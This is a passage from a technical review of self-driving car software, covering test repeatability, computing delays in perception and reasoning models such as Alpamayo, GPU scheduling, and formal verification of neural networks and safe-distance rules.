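Small differences in position probably caused the four outcomes at the junction, turning a safe crossing into a crash. Osikowicz and colleagues had concluded that TransFuser++ was not itself a source of flakiness, because its weights were fixed and its randomness was under control. If they were right, even a repeatable driver can be this sensitive. Engineers can test for such sensitivity by moving the other cars a few centimetres between runs, with a fixed seed so that they can replay any failure. A flaky simulator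 produces similar changes by accident, but they are hard to reproduce.

Repeatability is more clearly useful for debugging. To find the cause of a failure, engineers often remove parts of a test one at a time and check whether it still fails. If the test fails only some of the time, they can't tell whether a pass means they removed the cause or happened by chance. Valle and colleagues handle this by repeating the runs and comparing the results statistically, which takes much more computing time. They tried the method on a lift-control system and a small robot, and the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals.

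Huai and colleagues' tool relies on Apollo's planner being repeatable even though the whole system is not. It records the messages between programs, works out which ones the planner used for each plan, and reruns the planner on those inputs alone. The tool reproduced 97% of about 231,000 plans exactly, while rerunning the full scenario reproduced about 0.5%. It also reproduced the faulty plan behind each of the 658 collisions every time.

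The same approach could help investigators reconstruct an accident. If the car had kept its messages, they could replay the planner's decision, then change one input, such as making the car detect the pedestrian 0.2 seconds earlier, to see whether it would have braked in time. Huai and colleagues worked only with simulated collisions, and their tool had to estimate which messages the planner had read. A system that used logical time could record those messages directly.

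Repeatability also helps with regression tests, which check whether a software update has broken something that used to work. Suppose a scenario ends in a collision in 4 of 20 runs before an update and 1 of 20 afterwards. Even if the update had made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time. With a repeatable planner and recorded inputs, engineers can tell whether the plan has changed by comparing one run before the update with one after it. They still have to check that the new plan is safe, because a planner that no longer turns left into the waiting car may now hit something else.

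## Measurements of computing delay and its effect on crashes

A deterministic planner may still respond too late. Researchers have measured computing delays in laboratories, in simulators and on working vehicles, and many judge the results against a target of 100 ms.

### Where the 100 ms target comes from

In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Lin, Zhang and colleagues argued that a self-driving car should process the traffic situation within 100 ms. Nobody had properly defined how quickly such a car must respond, so they based this limit on human reaction times. They cited studies in which drivers took 600 ms to react when they expected a possible interruption and 850 ms when they didn't. The fastest possible human action took 100 to 150 ms, and they argued that the car should react faster than this to be safer than a person. They added that Mobileye and the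 online school Udacity had published similar figures.

This argument doesn't show that 100 ms is either necessary or sufficient. It compares the time a person takes to complete an action, including muscle movement, with computing time alone, and it leaves out speed and distance, which determine the real deadline. Lin and colleagues also asked for a new result at least every 100 ms. Since a pedestrian may step out just after the camera has taken a picture, a car that meets both requirements can take 200 ms to respond. At 50 km/h, it travels 2.8 metres in that time.

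The researchers wanted engineers to judge a system by measures as strict as its 99.99th-percentile delay, which only one run in 10,000 exceeds. A system making ten decisions a second would still exceed it about once every 17 minutes. The average delay is not enough because some runs take much longer. The researchers' localization program, for example, matched the camera image to a stored map, but had to search a wider area if it found no match near the expected position. On an ordinary processor, it took 41 ms on average but 294 ms at the 99.99th percentile.

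The researchers assembled a driving system from the best freely available programs and tested it on recorded street scenes to find out which computers could meet the target. The table gives the average delay of the three slowest programs, followed by the 99.99th percentile.

| Processor | Detecting objects | Tracking objects | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor (CPU) | 7,150 / 7,734 ms | 799 / 1,334 ms | 41 / 294 ms |
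| Graphics processor (GPU) | 11 / 14 ms | 5.5 / 6.4 ms | 20 / 54 ms |
| Chip with rewirable circuits (FPGA) | 370 / 370 ms | 536 / 536 ms | 27 / 27 ms |
| Chip built for one task (ASIC) | 96 / 96 ms | 1.8 / 1.8 ms | 10 / 10 ms |

Tracking has to wait for detection, while localization runs in parallel with both, so the slower branch determines the total delay. With everything on ordinary processors, the 99.99th percentile of that delay was 9.1 seconds. The best combination, with detection on a graphics processor and tracking and localization on single-task chips, reduced it to 16.1 ms. Moving only detection and tracking to graphics processors would have met the target on average, at about 41 ms, but the slowest runs would still have taken almost three times the target.

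Nobody drove a car with the 16.1 ms system. The researchers took the figures for single-task chips from published designs and their own simulation, and the totals cover only computing time. Running every task on graphics processors with eight cameras would have shortened an electric car's range by up to 12%, partly because the air conditioning would have had to remove the extra heat. Sharper images make detection more accurate, but none of the combinations met the target with the sharpest images tested.

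These systems are now outdated. Many developers have replaced the chain of separate programs with a single network that learns to turn sensor data directly into a path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes this change as increasingly common in industry. The paper still gives the 100 ms target as the typical requirement and reports that its own model takes 99 ms.

### Adding delay to a driving network

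In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) studied how much harm delay does by adding it on purpose. They used a network that takes pictures from one camera and directly outputs steering, accelerator and brake commands. It drove four routes in the CARLA simulator, each with no traffic, light traffic and heavy traffic, for 12 runs per setting. After the network computed a new command, the car kept following the previous one until the added delay was over.

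With up to 100 ms of added delay, the car completed 11 or 12 of its 12 runs and collided in at most three. With 200 ms, it completed at most one and collided in at least ten. Performance fell at around 150 ms, with collisions increasing before the number of completed runs dropped. With full-size images, for example, the car still completed 11 runs at 150 ms but collided in seven.

A buildup of steering errors can explain why the fall was so sharp. Suppose the car drifts to the right. The network steers left, but the car keeps drifting until the command takes effect, so it then needs a larger correction. Because the network is using old images, it keeps steering left after the car has returned to the middle of the lane. Each swing is smaller than the last if the delay is short, but beyond a certain delay the swings grow until the car leaves its lane. This explanation fits the results with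 full-size images, where the car crossed lane markings about 10 times per route at 100 ms and about 67 times at 150 ms, although the number varied greatly between routes.

The 150 ms threshold applies only to this set-up. From 100 ms upwards, Weng and Yun lengthened the time between commands along with the delay. At 200 ms, the car therefore acted on older images and received only five new commands a second, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The added delay was constant, so the results don't show what an occasional slow run would do.

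The effect of delay also depends on what the model outputs. A path planned for the next few seconds stays useful longer than a steering command, because a separate controller can keep following it from the car's current position. This may be why the older model in the road tests by Huang and colleagues still completed its route with an extra second of delay, at speeds of up to about 14 km/h.

Even in Weng and Yun's simulator, the harm from a 150 ms delay depended on where it occurred. They tested a network that used small images, with a delay of 100 ms, on most of the route and switched to full-size images, with a delay of 150 ms, near traffic lights. The car had no collisions in 12 runs and ran 17 red lights. With small images throughout, it had collisions in three runs and ran 43 red lights, because the lights were harder to recognise. The switching network took the positions of the lights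 from the simulator, but a real car could look them up on a map.

### Delays on working vehicles

Computing delay on the road changes with the traffic. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied test cars from the robotaxi company Pony.ai for three months, over more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles of driving. For every sensor reading, they recorded how long each program took, what surrounded the car and how fast the car was moving.

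Perception took 74% of the response time, most of it spent processing lidar data. This processing took longest when many objects were close to the car, because they reflect more laser light and so produce more data. The longest delays typically came in heavy traffic and near-accidents, when a fast response matters most. *Safety Score*, a shorter account of the same study by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of a program that removes noise from the lidar data, whose median delay was low but whose maximum was high.

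Delays also accumulated. The lidar delivered a new sweep every 100 ms, and once perception took longer than that, the total response time rose much more steeply. If perception takes 130 ms per sweep, the second sweep waits 30 ms for the first to finish, so its result is 160 ms old when it appears. If the software processes every sweep in order, the tenth result is 400 ms old. Software that skips old sweeps can avoid the queue but misses some of what happened.

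Zhao and colleagues found that lidar perception exceeded its 100 ms limit either a few times by chance or more than 100 times in a row, which is over ten seconds of driving. Such long runs are a problem for any design that tolerates a late result on the assumption that the next one will probably be on time. The research car that relies on a server for planning is one such design.

In one incident, a white SUV sped across a junction that the Pony.ai car was about to enter. The car recognised it within one lidar interval and braked hard. The researchers believe that a slightly slower response would have led to a collision. The same delay on an empty road would have had no consequences, so they proposed a "safety score" that takes account of the situation:

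score = k × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)]

In this formula, t is the response time to one sensor reading and θ is the time available before the car comes too close to another vehicle. The values α and β depend on both vehicles' speeds and accelerations, and k is 0.05 for a response within the available time and 0.1 for a late one. Close to the deadline, a late response therefore loses about twice as many points as an equally early one gains.

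In a comparison of different ways of dividing the programs between the ordinary and graphics processors, the arrangement with the best safety score did not have the best average, maximum or 95th-percentile latency. Results for the 99th percentile were similar to those for the 95th.

This is good evidence that the measures disagree, but weaker evidence that the safety score is the right measure. The score comes from the RSS formula for safe distances, and users choose some of its values. The researchers report that it agreed with the probability of collisions in the company's simulator, but they did not test it against crashes on the road. Their general point is still convincing. Two computers can have the same tail latency, but one that is slow at busy crossings is more dangerous than one that is equally slow in empty car parks.

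Companies seldom publish their computing delays in milliseconds, but PerceptIn, which built small, low-speed passenger vehicles, did. *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, by Yu, Hu and colleagues, reported in 2020 that PerceptIn's pods and shuttles had covered over 200,000 miles in the United States, Japan, China and Switzerland. Their computing delay was 149 ms at best, 164 ms on average and 740 ms at worst. Even the shortest delay missed the 100 ms target, but the vehicles usually travelled at only 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h.

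A calculation of how far away an obstacle must be for the vehicle to stop in time added 1 ms to send the command and 19 ms for the brakes to start working. It assumed a deceleration of 4 m/s².

| Computing delay | Distance needed to stop from 20 km/h |
|---|---|
| None (braking distance alone) | 4 m |
| 30 ms (radar and sonar shortcut) | 4.1 m |
| 164 ms (average) | 5 m |
| 740 ms (worst case) | 8.3 m |

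The shortcut in the table connects radar and sonar almost directly to the brakes. If something is too close, the shortcut overrides the main software, so the vehicle can stop for an obstacle that the cameras missed or the planner was too slow to avoid. The shortcut can only brake, and the ride is smoother when the main software avoids the obstacle earlier. In the field, the main software stayed in control more than 90% of the time.

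Nearly half of the computing delay came from sensing, mainly from converting raw camera data into usable images. Planning accounted for about 1%, so a faster planner would have barely reduced the delay in these vehicles. A test that started timing when the finished image reached the neural network would have missed much of the delay.

### Where a reasoning model spends its time

Unlike PerceptIn's software, many vision-language-action models write text before they act. Nvidia's Alpamayo family is a well-documented example. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses Nvidia's published code to trace the steps from camera images to planned path.

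The model first encodes the images, turning them into lists of numbers that a language model can process. In the next stage, called prefill, the language model reads these lists together with its text instructions and the car's recent movements. It can process all this input in parallel, and it stores intermediate results in a cache. It then writes its reasoning one token at a time, for example that it should slow down because a pedestrian is crossing. Each token depends on the ones before it, so this stage is hard to speed up with a larger processor. For action generation, another network starts with a random series of accelerations and turns for the next 6.4 seconds and improves it over several passes, using the cache.

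*Alpamayo-R1* gives the time for each stage on a powerful graphics processor.

| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3.4 ms |
| Prefill | 16.5 ms |
| Reasoning (40 tokens) | 70 ms |
| Action generation (5 passes) | 8.8 ms |
| Total | 99 ms |

Without the reasoning, the model would take 29 ms. A version whose action generator wrote the path as a series of tokens took 222 ms for that stage alone, which brought the total to 312 ms.

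At 50 km/h, the car travels about a metre during the 70 ms of reasoning. To measure the benefit of reasoning, Nvidia's researchers compared the model with one that had learned to produce only paths. On difficult recorded scenes, the reasoning model's best path out of six was 12% closer to the human driver's path. In 75 simulated scenarios, it left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for the other model, and came too close to another road user in 3%, compared with 4%. The average distance between such incidents was 0.50 km with reasoning and 0.38 km without it. But counting only the close encounters for which the car was responsible, the distance was almost unchanged, at 0.86 and 0.87 km. The other road users in the simulation followed recorded paths and did not react to the car, so these results are only a rough guide to behaviour in real traffic.

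The delay from reasoning is also justified only if the car acts on its reasoning. Training a version purely to reason better lowered the score for how well its actions matched its reasoning from 0.62 to 0.53. Rewarding consistency between the two as well raised the score to 0.85.

### How 99 ms can become 717 ms

Other researchers have measured much longer delays for Alpamayo models. Li and colleagues measured 717 ms on the same type of graphics processor before applying their FlashDrive software. Jeon and colleagues measured about 4 seconds on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer.

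| | *Alpamayo-R1* | Li and colleagues, before FlashDrive | Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | research version | Alpamayo 1.5, 10 billion parameters | Alpamayo 1 |
| Reasoning tokens | 40 | about 16 | 11 to 20 |
| Time per token | 1.75 ms | 18 ms | 99 ms |
| Passes to generate the action | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Total delay | 99 ms | 717 ms | about 4 s |

The time per token explains much of the difference. The model that Li and colleagues tested wrote less than half as many tokens as the research version but took ten times as long per token. Inefficient software accounts for only part of this slowness. After they removed much of the overhead, the 10-billion-parameter model still needed about 11 ms per token.

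The most likely remaining cause is the model's size. To write a token, the processor has to load the model's parameters from memory, so a larger model takes longer. Nvidia's researchers tested versions with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a speed of 1.75 ms per token suggests that they timed a small one. The number of images may also have contributed. The research version mainly used two front cameras, while the released models take four recent images from each of four cameras. A delay reported for "Alpamayo" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's size, its inputs and the computer it ran on.

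FlashDrive reduced computing delay from 717 ms to 151 ms through several shortcuts. Li and colleagues measured accuracy by the average distance between a planned path and the human driver's path, for a single planned path and for the best of six.

| Shortcut | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Combine small operations and start them together | whole model 1.4 times as fast | same calculation |
| Encode only the newest image from each camera and reuse earlier results | encoding and prefill about 3 times as fast | 0.2 to 0.3 m worse, but close to the original after retraining |
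| Let a small model draft the reasoning and the large one check it | reasoning cut from 272 to 58 ms, including the gain from combined operations | the large model can reject the draft |
| Skip four of the eight action passes | action generation cut from 114 to 48 ms | best of six 0.04 m worse, single path 0.14 m better |
| Store and process numbers less precisely | total cut from 176 to 151 ms | included in the overall result |
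| All shortcuts | total cut from 717 to 151 ms | best of six 0.08 m worse, single path 0.13 m better |

Reusing old results reduces accuracy because the model computed them in a different context. This barely affects the reasoning, since each new token depends mainly on recent ones, but it affects the action generator more because that draws on the whole cache. Li and colleagues therefore retrained only the action generator. Skipping the middle passes does little harm because the path changes very little in them compared with the early and late passes.

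The best of six paths became less accurate by 0.08 metres, about a tenth of the usual error. The improvement in the single path may matter more because a car follows only one path, and collisions in simulation also became rarer. Some of this improvement may come from the retraining, which the original model did not receive. The results are also averages over many scenes, so the shortcuts could have made the model worse in a few unusual ones.

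At 50 km/h, a car using FlashDrive travels almost 8 metres less before it can respond to something new. The model still misses the 100 ms target and produces 6.6 plans a second.

Alpamayo 1 normally writes separate reasoning for each path it proposes. Jeon and colleagues had it write the reasoning once and generate all the paths from that. Together with faster action generation, this cut the delay for six paths from 13.3 to 4.1 seconds. The best path was 0.02 metres less accurate on recorded scenes. The car showed no sign of driving worse in simulation, where it drove 137 metres before its first failure, compared with 132 before the changes.

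### The problem of variable-length reasoning

All these figures for Alpamayo describe typical runs. Jeon and colleagues, for example, averaged 100 runs of one scene. A worst-case execution time also has to cover the longest reasoning the model might produce, which the software limits to 256 tokens.

In practice, Jeon and colleagues saw only 11 to 20 tokens. On their computer, 20 tokens take about 2 seconds and 256 would take about 25. At the speed of the model that Li and colleagues started from, 20 tokens would take 0.35 seconds and 256 would take 4.5. Even the research version, which takes 99 ms with 40 tokens, would need about 480 ms with 256. An engineer who plans for the full 256 tokens must therefore reserve time that the car almost never needs, while planning for 20 relies on the model never writing more.

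Tests so far can't rule out reasoning longer than 20 tokens. Jeon and colleagues tested their model on 394 recorded scenes. Even if it never exceeded 20 tokens in those scenes, it could still do so in up to one scene in 130, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Longer reasoning might also be most likely in unusual scenes, where there is more to explain.

Lowering the token limit would put a firm bound on the delay, but Jeon and colleagues kept the limit at 256 because research on language models suggests that a tight limit can harm their reasoning. The car could instead stop reasoning at a fixed time and generate a path from whatever the cache then contains. This would leave enough time for action generation, which always takes the same number of passes. However, engineers would first have to test how well the car drives when its reasoning stops mid-sentence.

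FlashDrive's drafting method shortens the average delay but makes it less predictable. The small model proposes eight tokens at a time, and the large model accepts 5.6 of them on average. If the large model rejects most of a draft, it needs more rounds to write the same text. Anyone setting a cautious bound on the delay has to assume that this happens every time, so the bound could be no shorter than it would be without drafting.

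Action generation time is easier to bound because the workload is fixed. Jeon and colleagues calculated in advance how much memory it needs, set that memory aside and recorded the whole sequence of operations to replay in every later pass. This cut most passes from about 63 to 45 ms. This method cannot cover the whole reasoning stage because the number of tokens the model will generate is unknown beforehand.

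### Fast and slow models in one car

One way around the problem is to let a fast network drive while a slower model reasons. Jeon and colleagues note that developers often run a vision-language-action model alongside a lightweight driving network, which makes long delays in the larger model acceptable. Li and colleagues describe earlier systems, from 2024, in which a slow reasoning model guides a fast planner. The SWIFT design also pairs a fast path with a slow one.

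The slow model can help only with decisions that will still be valid when it finishes. Alpamayo 1 took 4 seconds on the desktop computer, which is fast enough to work out that roadworks have closed a lane further ahead but too slow for the pedestrian who steps out 25 metres away. The fast network has to handle her alone. Only the fast network then needs a guaranteed maximum delay, provided that it never waits for the slow model. It must also detect when the slow model's advice is out of date, for example because another car has moved into the chosen gap.

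Other designs use one model that reasons only when it needs to. *Alpamayo-R1* cites AdaThinkDrive, a 2025 model that learned through trial and error when to write out its reasoning. Nvidia's model reasons about every input, and the paper lists reasoning on demand as future work. Based on the paper's timings, a model that reasoned in one cycle out of ten would take 36 ms on average instead of 99. The slowest cycles would still take 99 ms, or longer if the model wrote more text, and would tend to occur in difficult situations. Reasoning on demand therefore saves computing power but does not shorten the worst-case delay, unless another system can drive while the model reasons.

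Two models also don't work independently if they compete for the same processor. On PerceptIn's vehicles, recognising the surroundings took 120 ms when it shared a graphics processor with localization, and 77 ms after Yu and colleagues moved localization to a separate chip.

Ali, Angelopoulos and colleagues, in *On the Necessity of Real-Time Principles in GPU-Driven Autonomous Robots*, tested how such competition affects crashes. Their simulated drone flew through a forest at high speed, using a neural network to choose its path. On the same graphics processor, they ran between one and ten unrelated programs, each of which used its own copy of the network 15 times a second. For each number of programs, the drone flew for about an hour with the standard Linux scheduler and about an hour with TimeWall, which reserves regular slices of processor time for critical tasks.

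With the standard scheduler, the drone crashed more often as the number of competing programs grew, but with TimeWall the added programs caused no such increase. The flying software used the same network in both cases, so delay from unrelated work can cause crashes even when the driving model is unchanged. A drone among trees has different deadlines from a car in traffic, so its crash rates don't apply to cars, but competing programs can also delay a car's software.

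TimeWall can protect the critical tasks only if each program declares the maximum time it will occupy the graphics processor. TimeWall then postpones any request that would run past the end of the program's time slice. A reasoning model can't declare a useful maximum for a whole text of unknown length, but it could for a single token. If the model released the processor after every token, the fast network could take over within a known time, however long the reasoning took.

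## Proofs, tests and safety cases completed before deployment

Measurements and repeated runs cover only the situations that engineers try, while a proof can cover infinitely many at once, such as every image that differs slightly from a given photograph. Researchers can now prove some properties of networks with over a hundred million parameters. They have proved more useful properties of the simple rules that can surround a network. Regulators still rely mainly on tests, audits and written arguments.

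### Searching for a violation

To verify a neural network, an engineer first states the property that the output must stay within certain limits for every input in a certain region. A program called a verifier then searches the region for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, anyone can run the network on this counterexample and see the violation. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property, but it often runs out of time before reaching either result.

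Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, simple units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with just two. One unit receives the input x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x ranges from −1 to 0.5, and the property is that y never exceeds 0.7. Each unit is either on (passing its input through) or off, so there are four cases.

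| First unit | Second unit | Possible values of x | Output y | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | x, so at most 0.5 | yes |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | −x, so up to 1 | no, for example at x = −0.9 |
| on | on | only 0 | 0 | yes |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 | yes |

Each case is easy to check because the network is linear within it, but it is hard to remember every case. A tester who tried only positive inputs would have found nothing wrong. Even Katz and colleagues describe this network's output as always identical to its input, which is true only when x is zero or more.

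Every extra unit doubles the number of cases, so ten units give 1,024 and 300 units give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids this kind of growth for every network and property. That is a worst-case result, and a good verifier can usually rule out most cases without checking each one.

The best current tools start by calculating rough limits. In the example, the first unit outputs at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so y can't exceed 1.5. The two units never reach their maximums together, so this limit is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1.2, even though that is true. If the verifier splits the range at zero, one unit is off in each half. The limits on y in the two halves are then 1 and 0.5, which proves the property. On a large network, the verifier keeps splitting wherever its limits are still too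 loose.

Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. For 41 of the networks, they proved a property of the output when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This took about 110 hours in total, and they ran out of time on the other four. The method needed about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

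Nine years later, the same networks are an easy benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered all 186 questions about them, many in about 2 seconds.

### How current verifiers compare with driving models

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, which had 3,618 questions. The time limit ranged from 20 seconds for a question about a small text classifier to an average of an hour for one set of aerospace questions. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five of the benchmarks.

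| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit per question | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
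| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Alpamayo 1.5, the reasoning model that FlashDrive accelerates, has 10 billion parameters, about 72 times as many as VGG-16. That ratio probably understates how much harder Alpamayo 1.5 would be to verify, because VGG-16 has a simple structure and some of the questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. Language models, including those inside vision-language-action models, are transformers, which are harder to analyse. The transformers in the table had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one component to make verification easier. Alpamayo 1.5 is more than 100,000 times larger than those transformers. A verifier would also have to cover every text the model might write before choosing a path.

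A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The networks that recognise traffic signs are about a hundredth the size of VGG-16, but no tool proved that any of their answers would withstand the changes tested. Each of the 45 questions was whether a network's answer for one photograph of a sign would stay the same if every pixel value could change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. In 36 of them, α,β-CROWN found a change that altered the answer, so no proof was possible.

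The regions in these questions are also very small. One benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera has moved by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved this in 93 of 100 cases, but a camera on a moving car shakes far more than that. Each proof covers only a single image and small changes to it. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour. At 100 seconds per proof, verifying them all would take almost six weeks, and the car would never see exactly those images again.

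Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate and therefore less useful in a robotic driver. One benchmark uses networks trained in this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. The standard version classified 84% of the photographs correctly, and for 66% a verifier confirmed that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range would make the answer wrong. In a version designed to resist changes of up to 8/255, the two figures fell to 57% and 35%.

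### Checking the verifier

Some verifiers gave wrong answers. On the competition's main set of questions, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another gave 58. The organisers can tell that a claimed proof is false only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported that the property held for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known violations, so a program that always answered "holds" would have received full marks. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

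Rounding can also make verification tools disagree. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 questions about an adaptive cruise control network, with 34 proofs and 16 violations, while PyRAT reported 17 violations. The two must have disagreed on at least one question, but the organisers penalised neither. Their rules accept a counterexample that misses the stated limit by up to 0.0001, because many verifiers use exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. If a car's network produces an output that close to a limit, engineers should leave a wider margin, whichever tool was right.

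The runner-up, Vibecheck, shows how much of this work AI can now do. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It scored 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344 on the main set, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. It handled the cruise control questions almost as well as the winner and found violations for 22 of the 45 traffic sign questions. The competition tested benchmark networks, not the software of a car on the road.

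Vibecheck is an AI-written verifier, and trusting its answer that a property holds means trusting the whole program. If a verifier instead produced a proof that a small, separate program could check, it would hardly matter whether a person or an AI had written the verifier. Ladner and colleagues name such checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. AI could also write proofs about conventional driving software, and a proof checker would accept or reject them by the same rules as human-written ones. Someone would still have to decide what to prove about the software.

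### Why "never hits a pedestrian" is hard to state

The aircraft networks have five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. An engineer can therefore write "the other aircraft is directly ahead and close" as a few ranges of numbers. A camera image consists of millions of numbers, and engineers have no formula for identifying the images that contain a pedestrian, which is why they use a neural network.

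They can work around this in several ways, each of which proves something weaker. For example, they can prove that small changes to a hand-labelled photograph don't alter the network's answer. This covers the same pedestrian in slightly different light, but not if she is turning round or carrying an umbrella. If the network misses her in the original photograph, the proof only shows that it will also miss her in the slightly changed versions.

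A second network can also define the region. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator draws small pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. Because the generator has only five inputs, the verifier can search all the pictures the generator can draw within a given range, even though the largest combined network has 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found violations of 12. The proofs apply to the generator's pictures, so their value depends on how closely those pictures resemble real camera images.

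The third way is to leave the camera out and state the property in terms of objects, for example that the planner must brake if the list of objects contains a pedestrian within a certain distance. This is much easier to verify, but it assumes the list is correct.

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* why these partial results are hard to combine. Their example is the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". It involves what the sensors register, what the software decides and how the car carries out the decision, and engineers describe each of these in different terms. Verifying any one of them may be feasible, but a claim about the whole car has to combine all three. For example, a perception team might prove that its network recognises pedestrians within 200 ms in good light, while the braking team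 assumes it does so in any light.

The rule is also incomplete, since it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out when the car is already eight feet away, or one standing on the pavement beside a moving queue of traffic. People fill such gaps by doing what is reasonable, and Leahy and colleagues regard writing down "reasonable" behaviour as one of the main unsolved problems. A car travelling at any useful speed can't guarantee that it will never hit a pedestrian, because someone can always step out too late for it to stop. A provable rule has to list the assumptions under which the car must avoid a collision, as RSS does for following distances.

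### Proofs about the simpler parts

RSS is easier to verify than a neural network because it consists of a few equations about positions and speeds. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) verified it with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In their model, the cars drive freely within their limits until the gap is too short, and then the rear car brakes, as RSS requires.

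The proof depends on a condition that remains true however often the controller runs:

x_r + v_r² / (2·b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here x_r and x_f are the positions of the rear and front cars, and the other symbols are as in the RSS formula. The left side is the point where the rear car would stop if it braked gently, and the right side is the point where the front car would stop if it braked as hard as possible. As long as the first point is not beyond the second, the rear car can still stop without hitting the front car.

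For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of half a second and the braking values used earlier, the RSS distance is 40.4 metres. In the worst case, the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for the whole half second, which shrinks the gap to 39.1 metres. The rear car, now at 21 m/s, needs 55.1 metres to stop, and the front car, now at 16 m/s, needs 16 metres. The difference, 39.1 metres, equals the remaining gap. Strauss and Mitsch proved that the condition still holds after every such step, for all speeds and all permitted values. They also proved that any shorter starting gap allows a collision, so the formula gives the minimum safe distance under its assumptions.

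They did the same for two cars approaching each other in one lane, where both have to brake. With the same values, two cars each travelling at 10 m/s need about 41 metres between them.

The proved model is deliberately nondeterministic. It leaves open a car's acceleration, the length of each control cycle (up to the response time), the number of cycles, and whether the car drives freely or brakes when the gap is exactly at the limit. A runnable program has to settle all of these. Strauss and Mitsch therefore wrote a deterministic version of the free-driving part, in which the rear car always accelerates as hard as it can and the front car always brakes as hard as it can. They then proved that this version is a "refinement" of the general model, meaning that the general model already allows everything the deterministic version can do. Since the general model never leads to a collision, neither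 does the deterministic version. A further proof covers the translation into Python, although it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

A car's behavior therefore doesn't have to be repeatable to be provably safe. In this model, a planner that chooses at random among the permitted accelerations is as safe as one that always makes the same choice. Strauss and Mitsch use the deterministic version for running and testing, where they want repeatable results. That version would drive badly, because it would accelerate at full power until the gap reached the limit and then have to brake.

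Like the original RSS proof, this one holds only if the computer never exceeds the response time. The model also leaves out tyre friction and covers only movement along the lane. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement to future work. Its safety is harder to prove because a car can drift left and then right without stopping in between.

In *CommonUppRoad*, Gu, Tan and colleagues (2024) go beyond a single rule and calculate safe plans for whole traffic scenes. They connect CommonRoad, a library of driving scenarios, to UPPAAL, a program that analyses timed processes. UPPAAL treats driving as a game in which the car chooses an action at regular intervals and the surroundings respond. It searches every possible sequence and discards any action that could lead to a collision or take the car off the road. The result is a "permissive" strategy, which lists all the safe actions in each state.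 Like the RSS model, it permits foolish behaviour, such as waiting at an empty junction until time runs out. A learning program then looks for an efficient plan among the safe actions.

On a laptop, the search for safe actions took between 0.05 and 29 seconds in ten scenarios. Five of the searches took longer than the 0.81 seconds available in the case of the pedestrian between the vans, even though the researchers had limited each scenario to ten units of time and placed the car close to its goal. The slowest search was in the scenario with two other moving vehicles nearby.

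When the researchers made one scenario longer, the search time grew exponentially, because each added step multiplies the number of possible action sequences. With three possible actions at each step, there are about 59,000 sequences of ten steps and 3.5 billion of twenty. UPPAAL groups similar states together instead of examining each sequence separately, but this only delays the exponential growth. Learning a plan without the exhaustive search took time proportional to the scenario's length, but a plan learned this way has no guarantee. The researchers had to verify it afterwards and train again whenever it failed, which could take longer overall than the search.

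Gu and colleagues suggest dividing long journeys into short sections and joining the safe plans for each one. That would need a guarantee that each section ends in a state from which the next can start safely. Their models assume that the car perceives its surroundings without error, so this method, too, starts from a correct list of objects.

### What the new UN rules rely on

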